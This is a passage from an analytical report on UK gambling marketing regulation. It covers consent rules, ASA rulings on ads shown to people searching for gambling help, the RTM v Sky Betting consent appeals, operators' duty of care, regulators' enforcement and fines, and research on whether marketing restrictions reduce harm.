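Since October 2020 the licence code has required operators to take account of Gambling Commission guidance on "high value" (VIP) customers. Before making someone a VIP, the operator must establish that the person can afford the spending, look for evidence of harm or vulnerability, and hold up-to-date evidence of the person's identity, occupation and source of funds. The operator must keep checking afterwards. A senior executive who holds a personal licence from the Commission must oversee the scheme, so the Commission can hold a named person to account as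 well as the company.

Lee Gibson's case shows what the older arrangements allowed. According to the law firm Cooley's note *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers*, Gibson lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019, and Betfair's VIP team managed his account for much of that time. When he sued, the expert witnesses agreed that he had suffered from a moderate gambling disorder, and the judge accepted that he had been a problem gambler from 2015 (Clifford Chance, 2025). He still lost the case, for reasons that bear on what an operator can be said to know.

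### Permission by product and by channel

The Gambling Commission's current rule on marketing permission, *Direct marketing preferences* (provision 5.1.12), came into force on 1 May 2025, postponed from January. Operators must ask customers separately about each type of product (betting, casino and bingo) and each channel (phone call, email and text message). Every option starts switched off, and customers can change their choices later. A customer can, for example, accept emails about betting while refusing texts and anything about casino games. On a site with only one type of product, the operator need only ask about channels.

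The Commission also limited how operators may ask for consent. If an operator adds a step for customers to confirm their choices, it may only let them accept or decline those choices, with one click to proceed. It may not encourage them to change their selection at that point. This prevents the common trick of responding to a refusal by asking whether the customer is sure about missing out.

The Gambling Commission's opt-in rule builds on existing privacy rules for electronic marketing and is meant to give customers more control. It complements the mixed-product ban in the previous section, since a sports bettor who never opted in to casino marketing should not get casino offers by email. But Keystone Law, a law firm, points out that operators need no separate permission for bonus offers and that the opt-in does not apply to push notifications, the alerts an app sends to a phone. The companion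 app Linky sent researchers dozens of these a day.

Provision 5.1.12 improves how operators ask for consent to marketing, but it cannot change why a customer agrees. A compulsive gambler may switch every option on because the offers feed the habit. The only protection left is then the monitoring duty in 3.4.3, which works only if the operator has noticed the problem.

### Casino ads for people looking for help

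An advertiser on a search engine may know only the words a person typed, but those words can reveal a great deal about that person.

On 18 June 2026, someone searched for "help with gambling" and saw an ad headed "UK's Top 10 Casino Sites", which promised fast signups and "Mega Bonuses". Smart Gravity, an affiliate that compares casino sites, had placed the ad through Microsoft Advertising. The ASA reasoned in its September ruling that a person making that search was probably looking for support with gambling harm and might well be trying to avoid gambling ads.

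Smart Gravity kept a list of negative keywords (words and phrases that should stop an ad from appearing) that covered gambling addiction, safer gambling and gambling harm. The company said it had found no searches containing "help with gambling" matched to its keywords, and sent the ASA screenshots of its search reports. It argued that no automated system could rule out every unwanted match.

The ASA also looked at the keywords that made the ad appear. Smart Gravity used broad matching for some of them, which lets the platform show an ad on searches related to a keyword even if they do not contain it. A list of exclusions covers only the phrases that somebody thought of in advance, so an advertiser that combines one with broad matching will sooner or later reach people it meant to avoid. The ASA said advertisers in this field should have "very robust controls" because the potential harm to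 vulnerable people is considerable, and held that Smart Gravity's were not robust enough.

The same thing happened to Optival, another affiliate. Its ad for the "Top 15 Betting Sites UK" appeared on 10 August 2026 after a search for "self-exclusion bookies". Evans (2026), in *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*, reports that Optival blamed the platform's automated matching and said it had not targeted the phrase. The ASA upheld the complaint in October.

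The problem had already come up in May 2019, when a search for "how to unsubscribe from all gambling" produced an ad for Casumo, the casino later criticised for its daily missions. The ad offered a welcome bonus and said "Create an Account & Play now!". Casumo also had a list of excluded terms, but it had not anticipated this phrase. It argued that people use "unsubscribe" about mailing lists, not about giving up gambling. The ASA replied that even people who only wanted to stop gambling ads were likely to be trying to reduce their exposure to gambling, and that some of them would probably be vulnerable.

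In all three cases the ASA ruled without evidence that the ad had harmed anyone or that the advertiser had meant to reach people in trouble. It judged whether the targeting made such people likely to see the ad. That seems right for search ads, because the advertiser chooses how widely to match searches and earns money from the extra reach. The advertiser could instead list the searches it wants and match them narrowly, though it would get fewer customers.

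In the Smart Gravity ruling, the ASA found a breach of rule 1.3 of the CAP Code, the general duty of social responsibility, whereas in the Casumo case it had applied rule 16.1 on gambling. Rule 1.3 covers every kind of product, though the ASA's reasoning still relied on the special dangers of gambling. A provider that screens an AI system's sales messages with a list of forbidden words would have the same problem, since people in distress often don't use the words on the list.

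### RTM and the boxes he ticked

In the leading British case on consent, a former problem gambler known as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG). The courts withheld his name because of his gambling history. He activated his account in April 2017 and had overcome his problem by early 2019, before he sued. He said that SBG had profiled him and sent him targeted marketing that fed his compulsion and made him lose more money. British law requires consent for cookies and marketing emails, and SBG also relied mainly on consent to justify using his data. The law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and the company must prove that it was given.

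According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account, and there was no evidence that he opened the policy behind it. He received no direct marketing for about three months. SBG recorded a change in his preferences on 26 July 2017 and began sending him marketing two days later. RTM didn't remember opting in.

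In 2018 SBG revised its process to meet the new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Customers had to scroll through new terms and a new privacy notice, ticking two boxes after each. Those already receiving marketing could then opt out or "continue with my current preferences". SBG's records showed that on 6 April RTM ticked all four boxes and continued. He did not remember this, and said that if he had ticked them, it was to make the material go away.

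### The High Court's subjective test

In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM. She divided consent into three strands. The first was subjective consent, meaning what the person actually thought about, understood and wanted. The second, which a company could rely on where the first was lacking, was a fully autonomous choice not to bother, as when somebody who could easily read a privacy notice skips it. The third was evidence, such as ticked boxes, that one of the first two was present.

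This framework deals sensibly with the ordinary customer who ticks the consent box without reading. He understands little about the data processing, but he freely chose not to find out, so his consent stands. RTM's case was different, in the judge's view, because he hadn't freely chosen anything connected with gambling. His acts of consent were bound up with his craving, and he experienced them as an obstacle to the next bet.

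She thought the 2018 process was good enough for SBG to assume, in general, that a customer who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But she held that when a particular customer challenged this, the company had to prove that the customer had consented, and could not rely on general probabilities. A company that marketed gambling to the public carried an "irreducible minimum risk" of being wrong about someone. She called the outcome a fine balance and noted that one could imagine worse cases than RTM's.

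This reading of the law is humane and matches how people describe addiction. It also means that two people could click the same button on the same screen and only one of them would give legal consent, while the company would have no way to tell which.

### The Court of Appeal's objective test

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent must be assessed objectively. The company must show that the person did something to signal agreement, typically ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Judges assess this from the communications between the two sides and the general structure of their relationship. They do not consider what was in the person's mind or whether addiction had impaired it.

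Warby began with the legislation, in which a person "gives" consent through an "indication" of their wishes, words that describe an outward act. He read the European cases the same way. In *Planet 49*, an online lottery had used a pre-ticked box, and the European court held that failing to untick it was not active consent. In *Orange Romania*, a telecoms company made customers who objected to the storage of their identity documents fill in an extra form, which the court thought unduly affected their freedom to refuse. Both decisions depended on what the company had done and what its customers were in a position to understand.

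Warby then argued that if consent required a subjectively free choice, every company would sometimes break the law without being able to know it, because no system, however careful, could guarantee such a choice from every customer. The problem would also affect businesses outside gambling, such as alcohol sellers, and it could arise without addiction, since a customer might tick a box because a blackmailer had told them to. He doubted that the legislators had meant to impose a duty that nobody could be sure of meeting.

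Warby also found the High Court's test too vague to apply. It implied that consent varies in quality and that RTM's was not good enough, but it didn't define how to measure that quality or how much was required. The law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones, and Collins Rice had accepted that RTM had capacity and even that he wanted the marketing. Warby wrote that if regulation leaves problem gamblers exposed, fixing that is a matter for the legislature.

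SBG also had a procedural complaint, which the court upheld. It had no proper chance to answer the theory on which it lost, because RTM had never argued that addiction invalidated his consent. He had mainly argued that he hadn't opted in and that the process was inadequate.

Warby's reasoning about workability is strong for consent, because a company uses the same consent form for many people and can only design it for people in general. Regulators can still use the objective test to protect vulnerable people, since whether a request was clear and fair depends partly on the kind of business and the kind of customer. Warby's example was a statement that might be unambiguous to adults but not to children. By the same reasoning, a company whose service attracts many vulnerable people might have to ask for consent more simply and carefully than others, though the court did not have to decide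 how much more.

### Did the person agree, and did the company know?

SBG and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had offered the court a compromise, under which consent might fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, that the customer had a gambling problem. This would have suited SBG far better than the High Court's test. RTM's lawyers did not adopt the compromise, and the court rejected it. Warby thought that it would require inquiries into both the customer's and the company's state of mind, and that what a company knows cannot logically determine whether somebody else has agreed.

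Warby suggested other ways in which a company's knowledge could matter. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not count as "unambiguous". More importantly, data protection law requires companies to process data fairly as well as lawfully. Warby said processing might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that a disability or outside pressure had overridden the customer's will, and a court could then consider whether the operator had broken a Gambling Commission code. These remarks were not needed for the decision, so they don't bind later courts, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks they may have made a different line of argument possible. SBG's own lawyers had similarly conceded that an operator could not rely on its "legitimate interests", an alternative legal basis to consent,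 to market to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know of the problem.

RTM's own case may not settle the point. The Court of Appeal held that it must return to the High Court, which has yet to decide his complaints of unfairness and other breaches, but left the exact scope for further argument. His existing fairness complaints concern the wording of SBG's privacy notices, not what SBG knew about him. The UK Supreme Court granted him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026. Its summary of the appeal, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists the issues he raised, including whether consent is purely objective. The Court of Appeal's test is the law for now but may change.

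Deciding whether RTM agreed takes different evidence from deciding what SBG knew. For his agreement, a court looks at a screen and a click on a particular day, and the answer will be much the same for everyone who saw that screen. To establish what SBG knew, it would look at his betting records, his messages and any warnings the company's systems produced. That answer differs between customers and can change over time. An operator may first learn something worrying about a customer months after he opted in, and his original opt-in remains as valid as it was.

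A test based on knowledge lets a company protect itself by not looking. The words "should have known" help only if something establishes what the company should have looked for. For online gambling, provision 3.4.3 does this by requiring operators to monitor the seven kinds of evidence, so an operator that ignores its own data can't claim to the Gambling Commission that it didn't know.

Luke Ashton died in April 2021, and his family sued the company behind Betfair, alleging that its failure to intervene had worsened a gambling disorder and contributed to his death. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026. *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), published by the chambers of two of the company's barristers, summarises the judgment. Mr Justice Swift held that an operator owes a duty to prevent psychiatric injury only if the injury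 is foreseeable. For that, the operator would probably need notice of a diagnosed gambling disorder, or of behaviour so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. The claim also failed because the evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder.

The family had argued that the licence code should create or define the duty. Swift rejected this because the regulator is concerned with a much wider range of harm and the code is too imprecise to apply in civil claims. The Gambling Act also separates a breach of the code from civil liability. He stressed personal autonomy and the difficulty of identifying customers at risk. Calculations of false alarms support his point about identification.

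Gibson's claim against Betfair had also failed in the High Court, which held that operators owe no general duty of care to prevent gambling harm and that licence conditions do not become implied terms of a customer's contract. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute* records that the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2025. His argument that Betfair knew or ought to have known about his gambling problem faced an extra obstacle, because he was claiming for money he had lost through his own bets, which negligence law very rarely compensates.

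As a result, what an operator must know before the law requires something of it varies a great deal:

| Question | What decides it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer consent to marketing? | A clear act of agreement after a fair request; the customer's addiction and the company's knowledge do not count | Court of Appeal ruling, with a further appeal pending |
| Must the operator stop marketing and new bonuses? | Strong indicators of harm, as the operator defines them | In force in the licence code |
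| Was it fair to use the customer's data? | Possibly, whether the company knew or should have known of a compulsion | Suggested by the Court of Appeal, not yet decided |
| Does the operator owe a duty of care to prevent psychiatric injury? | Probably notice of a diagnosis, or behaviour that shows a total lack of control | High Court ruling in the Ashton case |

There is a wide gap between the second row and the last. A customer may show enough signs of harm that the operator must stop all marketing to them, but not enough for the customer to sue if it continues. The Gambling Commission, which can fine the operator, is more likely than the courts to protect most of these customers. The fairness argument could narrow the gap, because data protection law lets people claim compensation, and the Gambling Act tells courts to take the Commission's codes into account where they are relevant.

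Gambling operators mostly have to infer a problem from bets and deposits, whereas people tell companion chatbots about their troubles directly. De Freitas and colleagues cite research that includes users who disclosed a mental health crisis. Warby's example of a customer who makes an affliction known would fit those users well, and a provider could hardly claim it had no way of knowing what they had typed into its own system.

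## Who enforces the rules, and how well?

Two regulators do most of the enforcing. The ASA rules on individual ads but cannot fine anyone, while the Gambling Commission can fine an operator or take away its licence. Customers who sue have mostly lost, so a breach usually goes unpunished unless one of these regulators acts.

### From a complaint to a ruling

The TikTok ad with the AI-generated young man, which Midnite's affiliate Limay Media placed on 3 July 2026, shows how the ASA handles complaints. Anyone can complain for free, and one complaint is enough to start a case. Staff first check whether the material is an ad that the codes cover and whether it may break a rule, and they drop many complaints at this point. They settle others informally when the advertiser agrees to change or withdraw the ad, and investigate the rest.

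In an investigation, the ASA tells the advertiser which rules the ad may have broken and asks for a response with evidence. In this case it heard from both Midnite and Limay. Staff then draft a recommendation, the parties can comment on it, and the ASA Council, a panel chaired by Baroness Morgan of Cotes, decides. The ASA published this ruling on 16 September, 75 days after the ad appeared. A party that thinks a ruling is seriously flawed can ask an independent reviewer to examine it, and the reviewer can send it back to the Council.

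The ASA usually orders, as it did with BoyleSports, that the ad "must not appear again in the form investigated", and it normally adds an instruction about future ads. It cannot make the advertiser pay a penalty, refund customers or give up what the ad earned. Limay had taken its ad down within hours, so the order changed nothing about that ad. BoyleSports' promotion had ended more than four months before the ASA ruled, and the company kept whatever it had made.

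Bad publicity is a large part of the penalty for breaking the advertising rules. If an advertiser ignores a ruling by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) can ask publishers and platforms to refuse its ads, or require it to have ads vetted before they run. The ASA can also refer licensed gambling operators that persistently break the rules to the Gambling Commission, which can treat the breach as a licensing matter.

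### Finding ads that nobody complains about

The people most drawn to a harmful offer may be the least likely to report it, so the ASA also looks for ads itself, which is how it found the BoyleSports promotion. In written evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee, the ASA said its Active Ad Monitoring system, which uses AI, covers more than 10,000 online gambling ads a month. The software picks out ads that may break a rule, and specialists judge them.

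The ASA also used the system on the ordinary social media posts of all the main licensed operators from August 2025 to March 2026. The software marked more than 700 posts for review, and gambling specialists assessed a sample of 388. About 85% were either not ads or ads that clearly complied, about 10% were borderline, and about 5% (some 19 posts) were probably ads that broke the rules.

The ASA called this a "clear and authoritative baseline" for compliance, which is too generous. The 85% mixes posts that comply with posts to which the rules do not apply. If a share n of the sample were not ads at all, the rate of clear breaches among the actual ads would be

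5% ÷ (1 − n).

With n at one half, that is 10%, before adding the borderline cases. The sample also came from posts the software had marked. If it marked the riskier ones, the breach rate across all posts would be lower than 5%, and if it missed some kinds of breach, the number missed is unknown. The sweep was still worth doing because it gave the ASA a list of posts to pursue without waiting for complaints.

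In June 2026, CAP followed the sweep with an Enforcement Notice on gambling ads that appeal strongly to under-18s. These notices warn a whole sector how the ASA will apply a rule, so they can change many ads at once, unlike a ruling on a single ad. The ASA began monitoring on 11 June and planned to act against advertisers that ignored the notice.

This kind of monitoring depends on being able to see the ads. A scan of public websites will not find an email or app notification sent to one customer, so the authorities must learn about those messages from customers, staff or the operator's own records.

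### Posts and companies beyond the ASA's reach

The ASA can rule on an operator's own social media post only if the post is "directly connected" with supplying a product or service. It interprets this fairly widely, so a post that builds interest in a match on which the operator takes bets can count as an ad even if it never mentions betting. But a bookmaker's general joke about football may count as editorial content, although it keeps the brand visible. The ASA says this limit protects freedom of expression.

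From January 2020 to mid-2026, the ASA decided on these grounds that ten cases about gambling posts fell outside its remit. It referred four to the Gambling Commission because the posts would very likely have broken the code if they had been ads. When the Lords committee asked what happened next, the ASA replied that it had taken no further action and that the Commission would have to say what action it had taken. Ten cases in six years is a small number, but the reply fits badly with the ASA's description of the system as "joined-up", because the ASA could not tell Parliament what came of its own referrals.

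A second gap arose because many operators that serve British customers have their registered offices in Malta or Gibraltar. The licence code required these companies to follow the CAP Code, but it was doubtful whether the ASA's remit covered posts on their own accounts. For years the ASA took "what action it could". In the summer of 2025, while preparing a ruling on a Maltese company, it received advice that this approach was legally unsafe. That September, CAP extended its code to cover overseas advertisers whose British licences require them to comply with it.

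Between 2019 and that change, the ASA treated 17 complaints about overseas operators' own posts and pages as outside its remit, and made 14 referrals to advertising regulators abroad. For several years, then, a customer could see similar posts from two licensed bookmakers, one based overseas, and the ASA would consider a complaint about only the other. It has published one ruling under the wider remit, the Thierry Henry case.

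### What the Gambling Commission can do

Under section 82 of the Gambling Act, an operator that breaches a social responsibility provision of the licence code also breaches its licence. Section 121 lets the Commission impose a financial penalty for this and set the amount itself, without going to court. The Commission can also review the licence, which can lead to a warning, extra conditions, suspension or loss of the licence. Operators can appeal to a tribunal.

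The best-documented penalty for marketing involves Sky Betting and Gaming, the company that RTM later sued. On 2 November 2021 its casino brand Sky Vegas emailed a "Bet £5 get 100 free spins" offer to 41,395 customers who had excluded themselves from gambling and 249,159 people who had unsubscribed from its marketing. The Gambling Commission's *Sanction for Bonne Terre Limited* (2022), named after the licence holder, records breaches of the duty to keep marketing away from self-excluded customers and of a rule against direct electronic marketing without informed and specific consent.

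The Gambling Commission decided on a £1.17 million penalty on 22 February 2022, 16 weeks after the emails. It did not need a full licence review or proof that anybody had gambled or lost money. Its chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, said in *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022) that the fine would have been "a lot higher" if any of the self-excluded customers had been able to gamble, or if the company had not cooperated and acted to prevent a repeat.

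The Commission has penalised SkyBet twice under the rule on marketing to self-excluded customers. CMS's *Gambling Commission imposes £1M penalty package on SkyBet* describes the first case, a £1 million settlement. The Commission found that 736 self-excluded customers had been able to open and use duplicate accounts, and that about 50,000 had received marketing by email, text or other messages. The second penalty was only £170,000 larger, though none of the self-excluded customers in that case gambled.

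| Operator | Amount | What the Commission acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Betting and Gaming, first case | £1 million | 736 self-excluded customers gambled through duplicate accounts; about 50,000 received marketing |
| Sky Betting and Gaming, 2022 | £1.17 million | One offer emailed to 41,395 self-excluded and 249,159 unsubscribed customers |
| 888, 2022 | £9.4 million | A number of failings |
| BetVictor, 2022 | About £2 million | Enforcement action announced in the same weeks |

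LBC's *Sky Vegas fined almost £1.2m after sending recovering addicts ‘free spins’* gives 888's penalty as £9.4 million. The Gambling Commission gave a total of £11.4 million for 888 and BetVictor, which leaves £2 million for BetVictor. Operators can therefore face much larger penalties than Sky's, but 888's penalty covered several failings at once, so it does not show how large a penalty for an unlawful promotion alone would be.

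### Is £1.17 million a lot?

The penalty was about £4 for each of the 290,554 people who received the email, or about £28 counting only those who had excluded themselves. Sky Betting's owner, Flutter, reported revenue of about £6 billion for 2021. The penalty was about 0.02% of that, or less than two hours' revenue. This comparison is a little unfair because Flutter owns many brands that had nothing to do with the emails. If Sky Betting brought in a tenth of the group's revenue, the penalty would have equalled about 17 hours of Sky Betting's revenue.

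In the usual account of deterrence, a penalty F works if pF is larger than the gain from breaking the rule, where p is the chance of getting caught. If a promotion earned £2 per recipient and the penalty were £4 per recipient, breaking the rule would be profitable with a one-in-three chance of getting caught, but not if getting caught were certain. That reasoning suits a company that breaks a rule on purpose. Rhodes called Sky's emails "costly errors", and a company would not plan to profit from an offer to people whose bets it must refuse.

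Penalties for mistakes matter because they affect how much a company will spend on preventing them. If checking every mailing list properly cost £2 million a year, an occasional penalty of £1.17 million would be a weak financial reason to do it. The possible loss of the licence is a much stronger reason, provided that operators believe the Commission would take a licence away over marketing. Two penalties of similar size for similar failings give them little reason to believe it.

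### The case against two regulators

In April 2026 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Gambling Reform and Peers for Gambling Reform published a joint report calling for tighter control of gambling advertising. The groups said the industry breaches its own voluntary codes, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK lawmakers unite to renew push for gambling advertising reforms*. Parliament debated the subject the same day. Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Advertising Debate* (2026) records a member of the all-party group complaining of relying "far too much on self-regulation" and saying that the measures had not worked.

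Self-regulation of gambling advertising includes both voluntary promises and compulsory rules. The gambling industry's "whistle-to-whistle" ban, a promise to keep betting ads off television around live sport before 9pm, is voluntary, and the ASA does not police it. The advertising industry writes the CAP Code through CAP and funds the ASA through a levy on advertising, but the licence code makes the CAP Code compulsory for gambling operators. Reformers have a stronger case against voluntary promises, which no regulator has to enforce. In the debate, the minister replied by pointing to changes in sport, including the Premier League's ban on gambling sponsors on the front of shirts from the 2026–27 season.

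The reformers also accused the ASA of failing to act on "content marketing", the jokes, clips and football talk that operators post on social media. Their report included a "timeline of inaction" and said the ASA had published no substantive rulings on it. The ASA pointed out in a letter of 28 May 2026 to Lord Foster of Bath, who chairs Peers for Gambling Reform, that it had published three by the time of the report and two more in May.

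The reformers' claim was wrong, but the ASA's record is not impressive either. It said in June 2022 that the vast majority of content marketing fell under the CAP Code, but it did not rule on such a post until September 2025. All three of its 2025 rulings on content marketing began with complaints from academics at the University of Bristol, who had also sent in a dossier of 100 posts. The reference number of the ruling against Eaton Gate suggests that the ASA opened that case in 2024, so it would have taken at least nine months.

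The Gambling Commission, like the ASA, can be slow. It took 16 weeks over the Sky emails, even though the company cooperated and establishing the facts only required counting. The ASA took under 11 weeks over Limay's ad and more than five months over BoyleSports. A body that can impose fines would probably take longer over a disputed case, because a company with millions at stake has reason to argue every point.

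Repeat breaches are a more serious problem. The ASA has ruled against Midnite three times within about a year, over the Alexander-Arnold video, the campaign about things that fail to work, and its affiliate's TikTok ad. This record suggests that an order to withdraw one ad has a limited effect on the next. It does not prove contempt for the system, because the cases involved different rules and Midnite had obtained clearance for its television and radio ads.

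A small number of rulings could mean that few ads break the rules or that the regulator does little checking. In August 2021, CAP issued guidance warning that urgent calls such as "Bet now!" would probably break the rules. The ASA has since upheld two cases on this point, against Coral in 2022 and William Hill in 2025. The ASA says that neither complaints nor monitoring has shown a significant problem, but a critic could take two cases in five years as a sign that it rarely looks for one.

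### The case for keeping both

The ASA judges the content and placement of ads in every industry, while the Commission licenses and punishes gambling operators. The ASA told the Lords committee that this division provides "complementary expertise and independent scrutiny", and that better coordination would help more than giving everything to one regulator. It also argued that making operators answer for their affiliates leaves one clear line of responsibility back to a licence.

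There is a good practical argument for withdrawing ads rather than imposing large fines. Most ad cases depend on impressions, such as whether a vein pulsing in a man's head suggests stress that gambling relieves. If the only penalty is withdrawal of the ad, the regulator can decide those cases quickly under a general rule and accept a few mistakes. If each decision carried a large fine, operators would have a fair claim to precise rules and a fuller hearing, and the regulator would probably decide fewer cases.

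The argument is weaker on the gaps between the two regulators. The reformers cited loot boxes, the random rewards that players buy in video games, and said neither regulator had taken charge of enforcement. The ASA replied that it had upheld several complaints about games that failed to disclose them. CAP had then issued an Enforcement Notice in February 2026, giving advertisers three months to fix their ads, and monitoring began on 26 May. The ASA and CAP have therefore acted on advertising, but disclosure in an ad doesn't change how the boxes themselves work.

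No one in the present system seems to have the job of considering bigger restrictions. The Lords committee asked about seven, including limits on ads in video games, in sports grounds and during sports broadcasts. The ASA answered that CAP lacked the power to impose two of them, a ban on influencer promotions and a ban on broadcast ads before 9pm. It said the code-writing committees had not assessed the other five and would consider any proposal on the evidence. It may be reasonable for an advertising regulator to wait for proposals, but then someone else has to make them.

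### The Lords report and the government's answer

On 17 September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee (2026), in *Gambling Harm—Time for Action*, called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising "as soon as practicable". The report follows up a 2020 Lords inquiry. The committee estimated that 1.0 to 1.5 million British adults are problem gamblers and accepted that a ban would shrink the industry. According to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026), the committee would exempt on-course advertising for horse and greyhound racing, and wants the government to assess the risk of lottery ads before deciding whether to include them.

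The committee also made recommendations for a transition, or in case ministers refused a ban. It judged the "partially self-regulatory model" insufficient and asked for a new framework in which the Gambling Commission would replace the ASA as the primary statutory regulator of gambling advertising (Evans, 2026, *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising*). Lord Foster, who chairs Peers for Gambling Reform, took part in the inquiry, so the overlap with the reformers' April report is unsurprising. However, the committee was cross-party and heard from the ASA and the minister as well as from campaigners.

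Having the Commission lead enforcement would change less in law than it sounds, because the Commission can already penalise operators for breaking the advertising codes. It would change who reviews an ad first and who is accountable for the result. A single regulator could not lose track of a case by referring it elsewhere. Whether the Commission would fine operators more often depends on how willing it is to use its existing power.

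Operators quickly disputed the report's data, its timing so soon after other reforms, and its view of the illegal market (Bjoerck, 2026, *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*). The committee had not been convinced that restricting licensed operators' ads would push customers to illegal sites.

In its November response, the government rejected the Lords' call for a ban on gambling advertising. According to Bjoerck (2026), in *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*, it said a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make licensed operators harder to tell from illegal ones. Ministers also worried about the effect on sport, according to Longley (2026), in *Where does the UK gambling ad ban campaign go from here?*, who expects campaigners to treat the decision as a setback and carry on. The government also rejected most of the committee's proposals on sport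 and online advertising, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*.

The government did accept one point, that section 333(6) of the Gambling Act 2005 restricts ministers' power to regulate gambling ads that appear online. Parliament passed the Act before most of today's online advertising existed. The government said it was "actively exploring ways to rectify the legislative deficiency" and would act once it found a suitable bill. Until then, the online rules depend mainly on the ASA and the licence code.

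## Do the rules reduce harm?

There is good evidence that gambling marketing makes people bet more, but much less evidence that rules restricting it have reduced harm. A rule reduces harm only if it changes what people see or are offered, that change alters how they gamble, and they are harmed less as a result. Most studies cover only the second of these steps, often over a few minutes in an online game. Few have measured harm, and hardly any have followed what happened after a regulator changed a rule.

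### Opting out of operators' messages

The most direct test is an Australian experiment by Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*. The researchers recruited people who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and said they were willing to give up direct marketing. They randomly assigned about 60% of participants to opt out of every operator's emails, texts, app notifications and calls, and to send proof. The rest carried on as usual. For two weeks in August 2023, both groups reported every other day on their betting over the previous 48 hours and answered ten yes-or-no questions about harm, such as whether betting had distressed them.

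| | Kept receiving messages (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Spending over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

Gambling Research Australia's *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024), the longer report on the project, presented this as the first real-world experimental evidence that direct marketing increases harm. Rockloff and colleagues were rightly more cautious in the journal article. The researchers excluded 151 people in the opt-out group, about 60% of those asked to opt out, because they never sent the required proof. The control group did not have to send proof, so the trial compared nearly everyone in one group with the most diligent members of the other.

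Rockloff and colleagues do not report what the 151 spent. If the 151 had spent the same as the control group, being asked to opt out would have cut average spending by about 15%, not 39%. If they had spent about A$231 each, a quarter more than the control group, the effect on spending would have disappeared.

The trial had other weaknesses. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, they counted only sports and race betting, and some people may have treated opting out as a cue to take a break from betting. The gap in the number of bets also narrowed over the two weeks, though the gaps in spending and harm did not.

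Most people who had agreed to opt out did not finish opting out, or did not prove that they had, even though they could earn up to A$50 extra for taking part. A rule that leaves customers to unsubscribe from each operator by hand will therefore probably miss many who want the messages to stop. This favours the British approach, in which every marketing option is off by default. The trial included only people willing to give up the messages, so it does not show how well that approach works for a compulsive gambler who switches every option on.

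### Offers and television ads

Earlier research relied heavily on surveys and diaries. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, 16 of them from Australia. In one diary study, bettors forwarded their emails and texts from operators to the researchers during a week of major sporting events. The more messages they received, the more they intended to spend and the more they spent. The Australian project behind the opt-out trial also ran a larger diary analysis of 4,020 observations, in which betting and harm rose with each message.

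Diary studies cannot easily show whether the offers or the heavy betting came first, because operators send more offers to people who already bet a lot. Studies of tracked accounts would help because they would record every bet and offer in order, but operators hold that data and independent researchers rarely get it.

Seven of the studies in the review suggested that advertising has a stronger effect on higher-risk gamblers, and three suggested that offers that reduce the cost or risk of a bet are especially influential. However, in a large survey of adolescents, the link between sports advertising and gambling disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. In another study, bonus bets were associated with more impulse betting, but exposure to advertising in general was associated with less.

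In consumer research relevant to the ASA's reasoning in the BoyleSports case, the Gambling Commission found that marketing free spins and bets as "daily offers" can lead people to think they should keep using them, and that the people it studied often did. It did not measure whether they lost more as a result.

The 2022 football World Cup provided a better test of television advertising. ITV shows gambling ads and the BBC does not, and viewers could not choose which of them broadcast a given match. In *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026) asked 365 men in England who bet on football to log their bets across the 48 group-stage matches. The men bet 16% to 24% more often around ITV's matches than around the BBC's, depending on how much time before and after the match the researchers counted. They were also about two to seven percentage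 points more likely to bet. ITV typically carried four to six gambling ads per match, mostly before kick-off, which the industry's "whistle-to-whistle" ban allows.

This is fairly strong evidence, and the researchers had registered their plan beforehand. However, the comparison depends on how the broadcasters divided up just 48 matches, so even with 365 men in the study, a few unusually tempting ITV games could explain part of the difference. The two sets of matches did not differ significantly in length, audience or the gap between the teams. Some men may also have bet on an ITV match instead of a later BBC one, which would exaggerate the effect. The study measured bets, not harm, and excluded men with a history of gambling problems.

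An ad's features may matter less than whether people see it. *Exploring the impact of slot game advert features* (2023), by the British research consultancy the Behavioural Insights Team, describes an experiment with 5,975 adults. Most features of slot-game ads made no difference on average to behaviour or to how likely people thought they were to win. The exception was giving more prominence to conditions that did not apply, such as "no wagering", than to those that did. These results are a problem for a system like Britain's, which relies on rules about content. However, the experiment did not test ads that promise relief from loneliness or debt, so it does not show that section 16 is useless.

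### Testing the bonus cap

The Behavioural Insights Team also tested wagering requirements before the Gambling Commission set its cap. For the Behavioural Insights Team's *Should wagering requirements on gambling bonus offers be capped?* (2024), 4,012 British gamblers earned £1.80 and saw an ad offering a matching £1.80 bonus to play a slot game. The researchers randomly varied how many times players had to stake the bonus. These are the results for those who chose to play:

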